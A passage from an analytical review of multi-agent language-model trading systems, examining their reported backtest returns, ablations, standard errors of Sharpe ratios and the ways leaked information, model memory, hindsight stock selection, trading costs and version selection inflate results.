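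A more recent system uses a critic instead. *TriAgent* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cost of sentiment analysis, since many firms send every text to an expensive model even though most are easy to classify. Smaller agents classify the text, and a language model reviews their outputs. The paper measures the results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses items in a category or puts the wrong items in it.

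The critic reached an F1 of about 0.87, and Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters did about equally well as the critic. A vote among three personas of a model of the same size scored only 0.66. This fits the earlier evidence that personas add little variety. However, the critic reviewed the work of different agents, while the voters were one model in three roles, so the teams differed in both procedure and variety of members. The comparison is also between two teams, not between a team and a single agent.

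Xu and colleagues also found that measuring how much the agents disagree can help detect false statements by the language model. Given one false output and one sound one, the measure ranks the false one as more suspicious 90% of the time. An investor could use this measure to decide which news items a person should read, without first having the agents resolve their disagreement.

### Forecasts and market prices

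In forecasting, the hardest benchmark for a team of agents to beat is often the market price, which already combines the views of many people with money at stake. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) directly compares a system from the investment firm Bridgewater with market prices. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. It also did substantially better than OpenAI's o3 model.

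These results are for the whole system, which includes a search pipeline and a supervisor agent that oversees the forecasts. They do not isolate what the supervisor adds. The researchers call search arguably the most important component of a good forecasting system, so better information could explain much of the advantage over o3.

The system did less well on MarketLiquid, a harder benchmark, where its forecasts were less accurate than the market price. But a combination of the two was more accurate than either alone.

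The earlier rule for averaging forecasts explains this once the weights can differ. Let $B_m$ and $B_f$ be the Brier scores of the market and the forecaster, and let $d$ be the average squared gap between their probabilities. If the combined forecast gives the forecaster a weight of $w$ and the market the rest, its Brier score is

$$(1-w)B_m + wB_f - w(1-w)d$$

Giving the forecaster a small weight improves on the market alone whenever $d$ is greater than $B_f - B_m$, the amount by which the forecaster is worse than the market.

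Suppose the market scores 0.12 and the forecaster 0.14, and their probabilities typically differ by 20 percentage points, so that $d = 0.04$. The best weight on the forecaster is then 25%, and the combination scores 0.1175, slightly better than the market. If their probabilities typically differed by only 10 points, $d$ would be 0.01 and the forecaster would add nothing, because its probabilities would be too close to the market's to make up for its lower accuracy.

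Accurate forecasts are therefore of little use to a financial firm if they only repeat the market price, but even a less accurate team can be valuable if it finds something the market has missed. Even then, the firm should not trade as if the team's forecast were right. In the first example, if the market price implies a 50% chance of an event and the team forecasts 70%, the best combined estimate is 55%. Any profit has to come from the five-point difference between that estimate and the market price, after trading costs.

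## What do the systems' own backtests show?

The reported returns of multi-agent trading systems are far above those of the strategies their developers chose for comparison. Most of those strategies were fixed trading rules or conventional machine-learning programs, so beating them can't show that a team is better than one agent. FinCon and HedgeAgents were also compared with single agents using the same language model, and AlphaCrafter was compared with a single-agent version of itself. AlphaCrafter's test is the closest to a fair comparison, and the team outperformed the single agent in both markets.

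### TradingAgents' three months

Xiao and colleagues backtested TradingAgents on data from 1 January to 29 March 2024. They list Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among the shares in the simulation but report results only for Apple, Alphabet and Amazon.

| Share | Buy and hold | Best fixed rule | TradingAgents | TradingAgents' Sharpe ratio | TradingAgents' maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −5.2% | 2.1% | 26.6% | 8.21 | 0.9% |
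| Alphabet | 7.8% | 6.2% | 24.4% | 6.39 | 1.7% |
| Amazon | 17.1% | 11.0% | 23.2% | 5.60 | 2.1% |

The system made money on Apple while the shares fell because it could take short positions. It returned about 25% on each of the three stocks, but the stocks performed very differently, so its lead over buy-and-hold ranged from 32 percentage points on Apple to 6 on Amazon.

The results don't compare the system with a single agent, include an ablation or account for trading costs. The researchers kept the test short because each prediction takes many model and tool calls. The Sharpe ratios were higher than they expected, so they checked the record of decisions for mistakes. They found none and concluded that the ratios were high because the system had few setbacks in that period.

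The paper's annual returns also don't match its three-month returns. A gain of 26.6% in three months compounds to about 157% a year, but the paper gives 30.5%. For Apple and Alphabet, the annual figure equals $e^{x} - 1$, where $x$ is the three-month return. This formula converts a sum of logarithmic returns into an ordinary return, so both figures may describe the same three months.

### How much can a short test show?

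A Sharpe ratio measured over a few months is only an estimate of how a strategy performs in general. If daily returns are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the annual ratio is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{252}\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + s^2/2}{T}}$$

where $s$ is the daily Sharpe ratio, $T$ is the number of trading days in the test and 252 is the number in a year. TradingAgents' test had 61 trading days. An annual ratio of 6 is a daily ratio of 0.378, which gives a standard error of 2.1. The 95% range therefore runs from about 1.9 to 10.1.

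Comparing two strategies over the same days is a little easier, because some of the same chance events affect both. If their returns have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the gap between their Sharpe ratios is about $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ times the standard error of a single ratio. On Amazon stock, TradingAgents had a ratio of 5.60 and buy-and-hold had 3.53. If the correlation was 0.5, the gap of 2.07 is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

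The gap on Apple is 9.5, more than three standard errors even if the two sets of returns were unrelated, so daily luck is unlikely to explain it. But the formula doesn't account for look-ahead bias, or for the possibility that the researchers tried several shares or versions and reported the best. It also doesn't show how the system would do in a different kind of market. When Yuan and colleagues compared TradingAgents with AlphaCrafter over a period of just over two years, TradingAgents had a Sharpe ratio between 0.98 and 1.37, depending on the market and the model.

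For ordinary Sharpe ratios, $s$ is small and the standard error is close to one divided by the square root of the number of years. A three-year test has a standard error of about 0.6. A true ratio of 1 is two standard errors above zero only with at least four years of data.

### FinCon, HedgeAgents and ContestTrade

The headline results of three other teams come from longer tests. The standard errors here use the formula above.

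| System and assets | Test period | Return | Sharpe ratio (standard error) | Trading costs | Single agent on the same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCon: portfolio of Tesla, Microsoft and Pfizer | October 2022 to June 2023 | 113.8% | 3.27 (1.2) | Not deducted | No |
| FinCon: eight shares, each traded separately | October 2022 to June 2023 | 17.5% to 82.9% | 0.34 to 2.37 (1.2) | Not deducted | Yes |
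| HedgeAgents: Bitcoin, Dow Jones shares and currencies | 2021 to 2023 | 405.3% | 2.41 (0.6) | Not deducted | Yes |
| ContestTrade: Chinese shares | January to June 2025 | 52.8% | 3.12 (1.5) | 0.1% per transaction | No |

The cost entries for FinCon and HedgeAgents come from Nguyen and Pham. They also describe ContestTrade's return as before costs, but Zhao and colleagues state that they charged 0.1%. FinCon and HedgeAgents both ran on versions of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, so the model's training data may have covered much of what happened during the test periods.

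Yu and colleagues compared FinCon on single shares with FinMem, FinAgent and two other language-model systems, all using GPT-4 Turbo. FinCon had the highest return and Sharpe ratio on all eight shares. Its lead in Sharpe ratio over the best of the other four systems ranged from 0.22 on Microsoft to 1.10 on Amazon. Each of these gaps is smaller than the standard error of a single ratio. FinCon's lead on all eight shares is more convincing, though the tests cover the same eight months and share prices tend to move together.

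FinMem and FinAgent also differ from FinCon in more than the number of agents. They have their own memories, tools and prompts, and they lack FinCon's two risk controls. FinCon's ablations suggest that those controls matter a great deal:

| Sharpe ratio | Google | Nio | Three-share portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FinCon | 1.05 | 0.34 | 3.27 |
| Without daily risk alerts | −0.01 | −1.00 | 1.14 |
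| Without lessons from training | −0.50 | 0.16 | 1.18 |
| FinMem (single agent) | 0.02 | −1.18 | Not tested |
| FinAgent (single agent) | −1.02 | 0.05 | Not tested |

Without the alerts, FinCon still had its analysts and manager, but it did about as well as FinMem on Google and worse than FinAgent on Nio, a Chinese carmaker. The alerts are calculated from the account's profits and losses, so a single agent could receive them too. Much of FinCon's advantage on these two shares may therefore come from a feature that doesn't require a team. The version without lessons is stronger evidence that the team helps, because it still beat both single agents on Nio.

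Yu and colleagues conclude that the lessons mattered more than the alerts. That holds for Google, but removing the alerts hurt results more than removing the lessons did for Nio and the portfolio.

The effects are surprisingly large. An alert only tells the manager to be cautious for a day, yet removing the alerts cut the portfolio's return from 114% to 15%. The researchers ran each test five times and reported the median run but not how much the runs differed, so readers can't tell how much of the drop is due to chance. They also say that FinCon led on every measure in both of its portfolios, but in the second, which held Amazon, General Motors and Eli Lilly, its maximum drawdown was 21.5%, worse than the 14.7% from holding equal amounts of the three shares.

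### What the meetings and contests added

Li and colleagues also compared HedgeAgents with FinMem and FinAgent, running all three on the same model. Over three years, FinAgent returned 262% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.80, and FinMem returned 222% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.20. HedgeAgents' Sharpe ratio was 0.61 higher than FinAgent's, a difference of about one standard error if the two systems' returns had a correlation of 0.5.

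The task also suited HedgeAgents, which has an optimiser for dividing money among Bitcoin, shares and currencies, whereas FinMem was built to trade one company's shares at a time. When the researchers restricted every system to Apple shares, HedgeAgents had a much smaller lead, returning about 160% compared with 135% for FinAgent and 120% for FinMem.

The researchers then removed HedgeAgents' meetings in different combinations:

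| Meetings kept | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All three types | 71.6% | 2.41 |
| All but the emergency meetings | 59.8% | 1.93 |
| All but the experience-sharing conferences | 50.7% | 2.01 |
| All but the budget conferences | 44.6% | 2.24 |
| Only one type | 41.0% to 45.6% | 1.67 to 1.96 |
| FinAgent (single agent) | 53.5% | 1.80 |

With only one type of meeting, HedgeAgents earned less than FinAgent, a single agent, and had a similar Sharpe ratio, so dividing the work among specialists was not enough to beat it. The team's Sharpe ratio was clearly higher than FinAgent's only with at least two types of meeting, and its return was higher only with both the budget and experience-sharing conferences.

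The meetings' effect on risk is less clear. The full system's maximum drawdown is 14.21% in one of the paper's tables and 8.68% in another. Without the budget conferences it was 12.02%, so the conferences made the drawdown deeper if the first figure is right and shallower if the second is. The paper's discussion of the emergency meetings uses the 14.21% figure.

In a further test on the first nine months of 2024, after its underlying model was released, HedgeAgents returned 68.4% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.1. The researchers don't report results for any rival over that period.

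ContestTrade's comparisons included another multi-agent system, MASS, which lost 19.1% while the Chinese market rose 4.4%. Its own ablations also show that having several agents was not enough. Zhao and colleagues removed each main feature in turn:

| Version | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ContestTrade | 52.8% | 3.12 | 12.4% |
| Without the model judges | 50.6% | 2.57 | 13.5% |
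| Without the research tools | 43.8% | 2.08 | 20.6% |
| Without the data agents' contest | 42.9% | 2.01 | 13.5% |
| Without the research agents' contest | 32.8% | 1.78 | 16.7% |
| Without any of these | 3.0% | 0.07 | 26.6% |

Without any of the four features, the team earned slightly less than the market. The contest among research agents seems to have contributed most, which is odd because its rankings barely predicted later performance. Each row comes from a single backtest, so luck may explain part of the order of the versions. If two versions' returns had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 0.9. Only the version with none of the features is more than two standard errors below the full system.

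### AlphaCrafter against one agent

Yuan and colleagues tested AlphaCrafter on the shares in China's CSI 300 index and America's S&P 500 from January 2024 to February 2026. One variant used a single agent for all three stages, in one context. Another kept the separate agents but coordinated them through written instructions instead of a fixed program. Every version used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran ten times. The figures after ± are the standard deviations of the annual return across runs.

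| Version | China: annual return | China: Sharpe ratio | US: annual return | US: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaCrafter | 18.9% ± 3.0 | 1.67 | 15.7% ± 2.9 | 1.34 |
| Team with written instructions | 15.3% ± 4.0 | 1.36 | 14.5% ± 3.3 | 1.28 |
| Single agent | 14.8% ± 4.6 | 1.15 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | 0.86 |

The full team beat the single agent by 4.1 percentage points a year in China and 5.7 in America. It also had smaller drawdowns, and its results varied less between runs. Replacing one of its three stages with a simple standard method lowered performance by 1.6 to 3.0 points, a smaller drop than from replacing the whole team with one agent.

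Over ten runs, chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap. It is about 2.3 standard errors in China and 3.6 in America, although these figures are rough because the researchers averaged only the middle half of the runs. If returns are normally distributed across runs, a comparison using one run of each version would put the single agent ahead about 23% of the time in China and 13% in America.

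The source of the team's advantage is less clear. Yuan and colleagues argue that a single agent loses or corrupts steps when it has to keep everything in one context. But the single agent also worked without the program that controls the team's handovers. Comparing it with the team that used written instructions instead of the program partly separates the two explanations. In China, that team earned only 0.5 points more than the single agent, well within the variation between runs, and the program added another 3.6. In America, it earned 4.6 points more than the single agent, and the program added 1.1.

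Separate agents seem to have helped in America, while in China most of the gain came from the program. The researchers don't mention giving the single agent as many tokens as the team, so extra computing may explain some of the difference. All the runs also cover the same two years, so their spread doesn't show how the versions would compare in another period.

The full AlphaCrafter team was not clearly better than methods that are cheaper to run, either. An LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes sequences, returned 16.3% a year in America with a Sharpe ratio of 1.38, both slightly higher than AlphaCrafter's. In China, AlphaCrafter had the higher Sharpe ratio (1.67 against 1.43), but the LSTM again had the higher return.

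### When removing an agent helps

*Toward Expert Investment Teams* tested a team of agents on Japanese shares over 27 months, with portfolios of 10 to 50 shares and 50 runs of each version. Most of the agents made the results worse. The version with detailed instructions and ready-made indicators had a higher median Sharpe ratio than the version with vague instructions for four of the five portfolio sizes, by 0.08 to 0.26. For portfolios of 10 shares, its median was 0.12 lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

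They then removed one agent at a time. These are the median Sharpe ratios for portfolios of 50 shares, calculated from the changes they report:

| Agent removed | Detailed version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Technical (price patterns) | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| Quantitative (financial figures) | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Qualitative (text of company reports) | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| News | 1.15 | 0.06 |
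| Macro (the wider economy) | 1.06 | 1.04 |

In the detailed version, removing any agent except the technical analyst improved the result at every portfolio size, and 17 of the 20 improvements were statistically significant. Removing the macro agent plausibly helped because the portfolio buys some shares and shorts an equal number. Its performance therefore depends on how companies compare with one another, and the state of the economy is the same for all of them.

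Removing the technical analyst cut the Sharpe ratio by about half to three quarters in portfolios of 20 or more shares. Most of the detailed team's success depended on that analyst, so the natural comparison would be with a single agent given the same price indicators, but the researchers did not test one.

An agent's value also depended on the rest of the team. Removing the news analyst slightly improved the detailed version but left the vague version with almost no risk-adjusted return. The technical analyst was essential to the detailed version in all but the smallest portfolios. In the vague version, it helped in portfolios of 10 or 20 stocks but hurt results in portfolios of 40 or 50.

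With 50 runs, the researchers could detect small differences reliably, and many results have p-values below 0.0001. But those tests measure only the variation between runs of the model. If the Sharpe ratios are annual, 27 months of returns give each one a standard error of about 0.7 from market luck, and more runs would not reduce it. The technical analyst clearly mattered in those 27 months, but price patterns may have been unusually informative then.

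### Does organisation matter more than the model?

Nguyen and Pham argue that the way agents coordinate affects trading decisions more than the choice of underlying model does. If this Coordination Primacy Hypothesis is right, replacing the coordination method while keeping the model will change results more than upgrading the model while keeping the method. They present it as a hypothesis still to be tested, and offer evidence from a live benchmark, theory and ablations.

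Nguyen and Pham describe ablation results that do not match the original papers. They write that removing coordination from FinCon and TradingAgents lowered their Sharpe ratios by 15 to 30%, while using a smaller model changed results by 5 to 8%. FinCon's ablations remove its risk alerts and its lessons from training, not the coordination between its agents, and each removal cut the Sharpe ratio by more than half. TradingAgents' published results contain no ablation.

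HedgeAgents' results are much closer to those figures. Keeping only one type of meeting lowered its Sharpe ratio by 19 to 31%, and replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered it by 6%. But across the six models Li and colleagues tried, the Sharpe ratio ranged from 2.16 to 2.88. ChatGLM-6B, the smallest model, produced the highest ratio, with less risk and the lowest return, 49% a year. Switching to that model lowered the annual return by 22 percentage points, while removing one type of meeting lowered it by 12 to 27 points. Whether coordination mattered more than the model therefore depends on the measure and on which models one compares.

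AlphaCrafter provides a more recent test. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT 5.3 Codex or Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the Sharpe ratio by 0.15 to 0.19 in China and by 0.03 to 0.09 in America. Having the agents coordinate through written instructions lowered it by 0.31 in China and 0.07 in America. The hypothesis holds in China, where changing how the agents coordinate had the larger effect, but in America the two changes had similar effects. All three models were among the best available in early 2026, so switching to a much weaker one might have mattered more.

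Nguyen and Pham propose settling the question by varying coordination and model size separately over 500 simulated trading days, divided among rising, falling and flat markets. That is about two years of trading, which is probably too short. If better coordination raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.5 to 1.8, and the two versions' returns had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference over 500 days would be about 0.45, larger than the 0.3 improvement. For the improvement to equal two standard errors, the test would need about 18 years of daily returns.

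## How much of the backtested advantage survives stricter tests?

Very little of the backtested advantage has survived stricter tests. When researchers kept models from seeing information from after the trading date, included trading costs, or tested more stocks over longer periods, most language-model traders earned no more than their market exposure alone would have earned. Most of these tests used single agents, and the few that used teams were small, so the evidence is stronger against the published returns than against teams.

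A backtest can overstate a trader's skill in six common ways: using wrongly dated documents, relying on facts the model learned in training, choosing shares with hindsight, ignoring costs, reporting only the best of many versions, and testing in one favourable period.

### Documents with the wrong date

Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 is paired with the 16:00 closing price. A strategy that trades at that price uses news that had not yet come out.

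Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports strong earnings or a better outlook, and sells short after the opposite. On 2026 data for 56 large American companies, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when Wang matched news by date, but lost 6.7 when Wang used publication times and traded at the next opening price. Headlines published after the close caused the difference. They earned 103.0 basis points per trade when matched by date, enough to account for the rule's entire profit, but lost 8.3 when matched by publication time.

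The remedy for leaks of later information is to filter documents by the minute of publication and then test the filter. Wang tests for leaks by replaying an agent's recorded answers on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, later information has leaked into the test. The choice of day matters because the agents traded only every fifth day. Wang planted 48 leaks, and the check caught all of them when it used days on which the agents made decisions, but missed 12 when it used fixed points in the period.

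### Facts the model remembers

Even when every document in the prompt is correctly dated, a model can still use facts it learned in training. Those facts are stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a date filter controls only what goes into the prompt.

Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

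*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this knowledge affects trading. Its benchmark, KTD-Fin, gives agents only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. When one agent could see a company's real stock code, it recommended buying more of the stock because the company was a "defensive blue-chip", though nothing in the data indicated this. When the codes were hidden and the numbers were the same, the agent declined to trade in each of 25 trials.

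Each remedy has limits. Telling a model to ignore what it remembers is unreliable. Testing only on dates after the training cutoff leaves a short test period, which has to start over with each new model. KTD-Fin replaces names and dates with labels in both the prompts and the tool results. To check whether models could still recognize the shares, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify them. The best model included the right share among five guesses 10.2% of the time. Five random guesses from the index's 300 shares would include it 1.7% of the time, so a few clues remain. But no model identified both the share and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time.

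It is less clear by how much memory raises returns. *Profit Mirage* (2025), by the five researchers who had built HedgeAgents, tested trading agents before and after their models' cutoffs. Sury reports in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that the best agents lost at least half their performance after the cutoff, and many had no detectable advantage left. However, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that market conditions also differ between the two periods, so a drop in returns does not by itself show that memory was responsible.

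Wang avoided this problem by running the same models over the same periods with and without real names. The names raised returns by only 1.3 percentage points on average, mostly because the agents held more shares when they recognised the names. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better with the names, even though it could recall 2022 well. In KTD-Fin, the one model that Zhu and colleagues tested both ways lost 2.1% with real names and dates and 1.8% without them. Memory of the test period therefore makes a backtest hard to trust, but it does not always produce a large profit.

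### Shares chosen with hindsight

Researchers often test agents on well-known companies, many of which are well known because their shares have done well. Wang's list of 56 companies has this flaw, and Wang measured its effect. Without any decisions by agents, an investor who held equal amounts of all 56 would have earned 40.1% in 2020, about 23 percentage points more than the 17.2% earned by a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

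FinCon's stock selection used later information in a less obvious way. Yu and colleagues limited the pool for their portfolios to companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have applied that rule when the test began, because the test-period articles did not exist yet. Xu and colleagues identified the problem but did not estimate its effect on FinCon's returns. The usual remedy is to choose from companies that were in an index on each past date, including those that later failed or left the stock exchange.

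### Trading costs and the price of each trade

In *The Alpha Illusion* (2026), Ye, Han and colleagues reproduced TradingAgents on five shares over a year. Xu and colleagues report that the portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. The original TradingAgents paper reported ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 for single shares over three months.

A Sharpe ratio from one year of data has a standard error of about 1, so neither 0.43 nor 0.22 is distinguishable from zero. The effect of costs is more certain than either ratio, because both were measured over the same year. Xu and colleagues add that the published results lack the detail needed to recalculate the portfolio's ratio or account for all of its costs.

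Trading costs can also cancel out the profit from a real but small signal. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna score the tone of each day's headlines, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. The correlation was statistically significant, but a strategy that followed the scores would have replaced 82% of its top-ranked shares every day. A cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have removed the profit. Xia and colleagues warn that papers on trading agents often confuse this kind of correlation with a return an investor could earn.

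Assumptions about the price and timing of trades can even change which system looks best. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, ran 12 strategies, five of which used language models, through the same artificial price histories. In the ideal setting, every order was filled immediately at the closing price. A more realistic setting added delays, partly filled orders and price changes caused by the trades.

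Xue compared the two rankings by Kendall's tau ($\tau$), which is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of pairs that keep their order is

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

In calm markets, $\tau$ was 0.82, so about 6 of the 66 pairs of strategies changed order. In volatile markets it was 0.21, and about 26 pairs changed order. The strategy using DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to second, while a conventional strategy that balances risk among assets fell from first to sixth.

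These figures are uncertain because each run had only 12 trading decisions and the main test used two assets. In a similar test with ten assets, $\tau$ was 0.85 even in volatile markets. Still, if a team and a single agent trade at different rates, their ranking could change with the execution assumptions, so a comparison between them should use several sets of assumptions.

### The best version in the best period

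Researchers can vary an agent's prompts, memory, underlying model and many other settings. If they report only the version that did best in the test, luck will make it look better than it is. Suppose they try 12 versions over six months, none with any skill. Each version's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.41. If the correlation between any two versions' returns is 0.8, the highest of the 12 ratios will average

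$$1.63 \times 1.41 \times \sqrt{1-0.8} = 1.03$$

where 1.63 is the average highest value among 12 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If the versions' returns were unrelated, the average would be 2.3. A team usually has more settings than a single agent, such as the number of roles and the rounds of debate, which gives researchers more chances to find a lucky version.

Running each version several times doesn't correct for this, because every run uses the same market history. Yu, Li and colleagues chose FinMem's risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test period. They also ran five trials and a significance test, but a setting that happened to suit those months could do well in every trial.

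One of Wang's experiments shows how misleading a result from a single period can be. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least half of its account in cash. This raised its return by 24.3 percentage points in 2022, when the market fell, and lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020, when the market crashed and then recovered. Across three periods, including 2026, the average effect was 0.1 points. A researcher who tested only 2022 could have repeated the experiment many times and still believed that the rule greatly improved returns.

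To correct for selection, researchers can choose a version using one period and test it on another they have not looked at. They can also calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio, which accounts for how high the best of many attempts would be expected to score by luck. This calculation requires a record of every version they tried, including the failures. Xu and colleagues found no such correction in the papers they reviewed.

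The short length of the test is a better reason to doubt TradingAgents' high Sharpe ratios than the direction of the market. Nguyen and Pham attribute the ratios to a short test during rallies in all three shares, but Apple's shares fell in those months, and TradingAgents had its highest ratio on Apple.

### What the published papers disclose

Xu and colleagues checked 18 papers against six requirements, one for each kind of threat. In 20 of the 108 checks, the requirement did not apply, for example because the paper reported no trading results. In the other 88, they marked the requirement as fully documented, partly documented or not reported.

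| Requirement | Papers it applied to | Fully documented | Partly documented | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of information | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Model's memory | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Selection of versions and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Different market periods | 14 | 4 or 6 | 8 or 6 | 2 |

No paper fully met any of the first five requirements. The number that met the sixth, on market periods, is uncertain because the article's table and text disagree. The table lists six papers as fully meeting it, including FinCon, but the text lists only four and excludes FinCon because it described just one period of high volatility. TradingAgents disclosed nothing relevant on four of the six requirements. HedgeAgents gave partial information on most of the six and reported separate results for three market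 periods.

Nguyen and Pham scored the systems on five similar standards, and none met more than two. FinCon and HedgeAgents met two, while TradingAgents and ContestTrade met one. These scores may still be too high. HedgeAgents received credit for preventing the use of remembered facts, but its underlying model may have learned about the test period in training, and Xu and colleagues found no disclosure of whether it had.

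Incomplete reporting does not prove the gains false, since a careful experiment may be poorly written up. Xu and colleagues make the same point, and they did not rerun any system or estimate how much the missing safeguards had raised returns. They also chose their papers to cover a variety of designs, so the counts do not represent the whole field. The audit shows that readers cannot tell from these papers whether the returns came from skill, so new tests are needed to find out.

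### Retests of published systems

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a testing framework called FINSABER and used it to retest FinMem and FinAgent, both single agents. They first repeated FinMem's original test, from October 2022 to April 2023, with a small commission on each trade:

| Share | FinMem's reported return | Retest with GPT-4o mini | Retest with GPT-4o | Buy and hold |
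|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% | 43.1% |
| Amazon | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% | 21.2% |

All eight retests produced lower returns than the original paper had reported. FinMem still beat buy-and-hold on Tesla with both models and on Amazon with one, so some of its advantage remained.

Nguyen and Pham highlight a larger reversal from the same research, in which FinMem's 23% gain on Microsoft became a 22% loss when the test ran for eight months instead of six and included trading costs. Costs probably explain little of the change, since the commission was about half a cent per share, with a minimum of 99 cents per order. The result seems to depend mainly on the test dates and the underlying model, and perhaps on chance differences between runs.

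Li, Kim and colleagues then tested the agents on data from 2004 to 2024, with shares drawn from companies in the S&P 500 at the time. On randomly chosen shares, FinMem lost 0.1% a year and FinAgent earned 4.5%, while buy-and-hold earned 6.7%. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than buy-and-hold (14.0% against 9.9%) but had a much lower Sharpe ratio. The models had probably learned about many of these years in training, so any effect of that knowledge should have raised their returns.

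FINSABER also tests one agent from FinCon's team, the one that selects shares. Buying and holding its choices earned 6.9% a year, compared with 6.7% for random choices and 9.9% for shares that had recently performed well. This is weak evidence of how well FinCon trades, because its trading also depends on its analysts, manager and risk controls.

Besides the study by Ye and colleagues, one other paper retests a whole team of agents. *F²Agent* (2026) presents a rival trading system and compares it with TradingAgents and FinAgent, among others. The annualised returns it reports are about twice the cumulative returns, which suggests that the test lasted about six months.

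| Share | Buy and hold | FinAgent (single agent) | TradingAgents (team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, annualised return | 28.0% | 33.7% | −8.6% |
| Amazon, cumulative return | 14.3% | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| Alphabet, cumulative return | 53.2% | 54.1% | 33.4% |

TradingAgents trailed both buy-and-hold and the single agent, FinAgent, on all three shares, the same three for which its own paper had reported returns of 23% to 27%. But the researchers who ran this test were promoting their own system and had little reason to tune a competitor's well. FinAgent and TradingAgents also differ in their tools and prompts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using a team instead of one agent.

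### Skill or exposure to the market?

A trader can make money in a fair backtest without any skill at choosing shares. Wang tested for this with six models in three markets: a rise in 2026, a long fall in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The agents saw each headline only after its publication, and their orders went through at the next opening price, with trading costs included. Wang then split each return into the part explained by exposure to four factors (the overall market, company size, growth shares and recent winners) and the remainder, called alpha.

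None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, the four exposures accounted for 78% of the combined size of the return's parts. A single run is a weak test because the typical standard error of its alpha was 7.2 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of about 14% would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1% that nearly excludes a positive average.

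Wang also compared each purchase and sale with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. On average, a run's decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random trades, where 50 would mean no skill. The agents preferred shares with good news, but two of the models earned about as much when Wang hid the headlines or replaced them with another company's. Prices probably already reflected most of the news by the time the agents could trade.

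Luck had a large effect on individual results. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, which determined how Wang disguised the shares, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A ranking based on one run of each model could therefore put many of them in the wrong order.

KTD-Fin's results point the same way. Ten single agents traded Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026 without knowing their names or the dates, and five beat the index's return of 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues divided each day's portfolio return $R_t$ into three parts:

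$$R_t = f_t + \sum_k X_{k,t-1}\lambda_{k,t} + \alpha_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the return common to all shares, $X_{k,t-1}$ is the portfolio's exposure to style $k$, such as momentum or volatility, and $\lambda_{k,t}$ is the return on that style. The remainder, $\alpha_t$, comes from choosing particular shares. These are the contributions, in percentage points, for five of the ten agents, averaged over runs:

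| Underlying model | Total | Choice of shares | Style | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.3 | −0.7 | 29.2 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 0.2 | 16.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9 | −14.9 | 11.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4 | −38.5 | 23.6 | 38.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | 22.0 | 32.1 |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 avoided losing money through its choice of shares, and its gain was close to zero. The four agents that chose worst also traded most, turning over their accounts 73 to 101 times a year, compared with 14 to 44 times for the other six. At KTD-Fin's charges, 100 turnovers a year would cost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on whether a turnover includes both buying and selling.

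### What carries over to teams

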